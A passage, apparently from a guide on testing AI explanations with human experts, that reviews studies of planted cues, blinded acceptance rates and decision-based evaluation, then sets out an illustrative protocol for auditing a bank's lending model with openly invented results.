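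The test also needs a normal model, because an explanation can suggest a fault where there is none. Adebayo and colleagues compared one method's maps for dog pictures containing the tag with a map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it. An expert who rejected both models would not be distinguishing the faulty model from the normal one.

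*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some methods may be effective at revealing unknown cues. But the score it proposes compares explanation methods, and a method can score well even if a busy reader notices nothing in its explanations.

The cue must also leave the experts' evidence visible. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) plants coloured squares in images without covering the regions that people had marked as reasons. Those squares are easy to see, but *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points to research in which networks exploited features of medical images that aren't obvious to people. Officers who catch a planted cue may still miss a subtler one.

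AI agents could make such audits cheaper. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), agents rate the internal features of a model that reads chest X-rays on a scale from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue). The agents' instructions mention shortcut learning and list examples, so the agents resemble the group that Adebayo and colleagues warned. Their ratings can't show whether a radiologist who hadn't been warned would notice the same fault.

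### Hide who wrote the explanation

Experts may judge an explanation differently if they know that a machine produced it. Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI*, propose a blind comparison. A lead expert sends out tasks, and a computer randomly assigns each one to another expert or to the machine. The lead expert accepts or rejects each answer under written guidelines, without knowing that a machine is involved. The result is a pair of acceptance rates:

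acceptance rate = accepted answers / answers judged

If a senior loan officer accepts 54 of 60 explanations from colleagues and 48 of 60 from the model, the acceptance rates are 90% and 80%.

The guidelines are important because the officer will otherwise apply personal taste. The two sources must also use the same format, since a colleague's handwritten paragraph next to a bar chart would show the officer which explanation came from the colleague.

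Blinding can work in practice. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists reviewed diagnostic material from either junior colleagues or an AI system and tried to guess the source. They were right in 407 cases, wrong in 378 and unsure in 734, so 52% of their guesses were right.

But the lead expert still sees only the explanation, so the acceptance rate measures plausibility. The same limit applies when experts judge written legal reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether a model's assessment of a human-rights case contained four expected steps. The study excluded the model's hidden working by design, so it is a fair test of the argument but not of how the model decided.

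Saralajew and colleagues also suggest a version in which explanations help with a task. The lead expert has slight red-green colour blindness and must quickly verify a number hidden in coloured dots. A highlight that helps the expert see the number should raise the acceptance rate. They hadn't yet run this experiment. It would measure usefulness, which is an improvement, but a highlight drawn by an unrelated program would help just as much.

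### Measure the decisions people make

If officers will use explanations to make decisions, the bank should measure those decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows why easier substitutes are risky. The study used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether the fat content exceeded a given level. The AI's judgments were explained with either four similar meals or a list of ingredients.

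In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, which is a common proxy task. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's advice with explanations.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Real decisions: people who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
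| Real decisions: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decisions: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the real task, people preferred the explanations that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The proxy task showed the opposite preference and no difference in performance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Explanations raised overall accuracy from 68% with advice alone to 74%, but people still did no better than the AI would have by itself.

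Eleven other people did the real task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made the participants examine the explanations more carefully. Thinking aloud is useful for collecting reasons, but a bank should leave it out of a test of normal decisions.

Medical research on explainable AI still relies on opinions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The study it considered most rigorous compared explanations by the understanding, trust and satisfaction of 118 non-experts.

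A decision test must also include wrong advice. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study of acute respiratory failure in which biased models could mislead clinicians even when the advice came with explanations.

Human reasons can sometimes make explanations more useful in such a test. In *Selective Explanations* (Lai et al., 2023), people judged whether film reviews were positive, with help from a model that highlighted ten important words. The selective version greyed out words that earlier participants would probably have considered irrelevant. The model was wrong on half of the randomly sampled reviews. With selective explanations, people accepted 31.5% of its wrong answers instead of 44.4%, and their accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%.

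The practical gain would be smaller. The reported figures imply that people accepted about 95% of the model's right answers with selective explanations and 94% without. The model is normally right 85.2% of the time, and at that rate the same behaviour would raise accuracy from about 88% to 91%. The result is promising but not settled, partly because the effect disappeared when everyone saw the same 20 reviews, two of which caused many of the mistakes.

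Greying out words like "this" and "to" probably helped because wrong predictions often rested on them, so readers could see how little evidence the model had. The study only appears to contradict the case against making explanations look familiar, because the greyed words stayed visible and readers could still see what the model had used. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the words would make the explanations less faithful.

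### A protocol for a lending model

Suppose a bank wants to show feature attributions to its loan officers. All the results below are invented.

1. **Plan.** The bank freezes the model and the explanation method, and writes down its questions and pass marks.
2. **Recruit.** It recruits 36 officers from several branches. Six supply reasons, and the other 30 take part only in steps 7 and 8.
3. **Record reasons.** The six complete the sample form for 150 files before seeing any model output. Three months later they repeat 20 files in a new order. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* used the same gap and also reshuffled its images, so that clinicians would be less likely to remember them.
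4. **Intervene.** On 500 files, changing the facts that the explanation names moves the estimate by 21 points on average. Changing as many other facts moves it by 5. The explanations pass.
5. **Compare with the officers.** The two facts that the explanation ranks highest match an officer's top two on 68% of files. Officers match one another on 72%, and always naming missed payments and debt would score 55%. On 9% of files the explanation names postcode, which no officer does.
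6. **Test the rules.** Bank policy is to refuse anyone with two missed payments, or with debts above half a year's income. On files that isolate each condition, the model is right 97% of the time for missed payments but only 71% for debt, because it treats a debt of £15,000 much the same whatever the income. In 400 pairs of files that differ only in postcode, the decision changes in 24.
7. **Measure decisions.** The 30 officers decide 48 past loans whose outcomes the bank knows. The model is wrong on 16. For each officer, a computer picks half the right and half the wrong recommendations to come with an explanation. Ten practice files with correct advice come first, as in the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, to give the model some credibility. Officers accept 50% of the wrong recommendations without explanations and 38% with them (95% interval for the difference: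 3 to 21 points). Their acceptance of right recommendations barely changes.
8. **Plant a cue.** The bank trains one copy of the model to rely on the version number of the application form, and a second copy without that fault. Fifteen officers review each copy, with the version number visible in the files. A colleague who doesn't know which copy they saw reads their comments, much as the adjudicators in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* worked blind. Five officers question the version number in the faulty copy, and one does so in the sound copy. This step comes last because it could make officers suspicious in step 7.

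These results would allow the bank to write:

On files like those we tested, the model's estimates depend heavily on the facts named in its explanations, and these are usually facts our officers would cite. The model follows our policy on missed payments but not on debt. Changing only the postcode reversed 6% of its decisions. Explanations helped officers reject wrong recommendations on past loans, but we have not tested this on applicants we would normally refuse. Most officers missed a false cue we planted, so we do not rely on them to find unknown faults.

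The bank couldn't claim that the model reasons like a loan officer, and step 6 gives it good evidence that the model doesn't. It should fix the faults with debt and postcode before using the model, then repeat steps 4 to 8 on the new version, with officers who haven't seen the test files.
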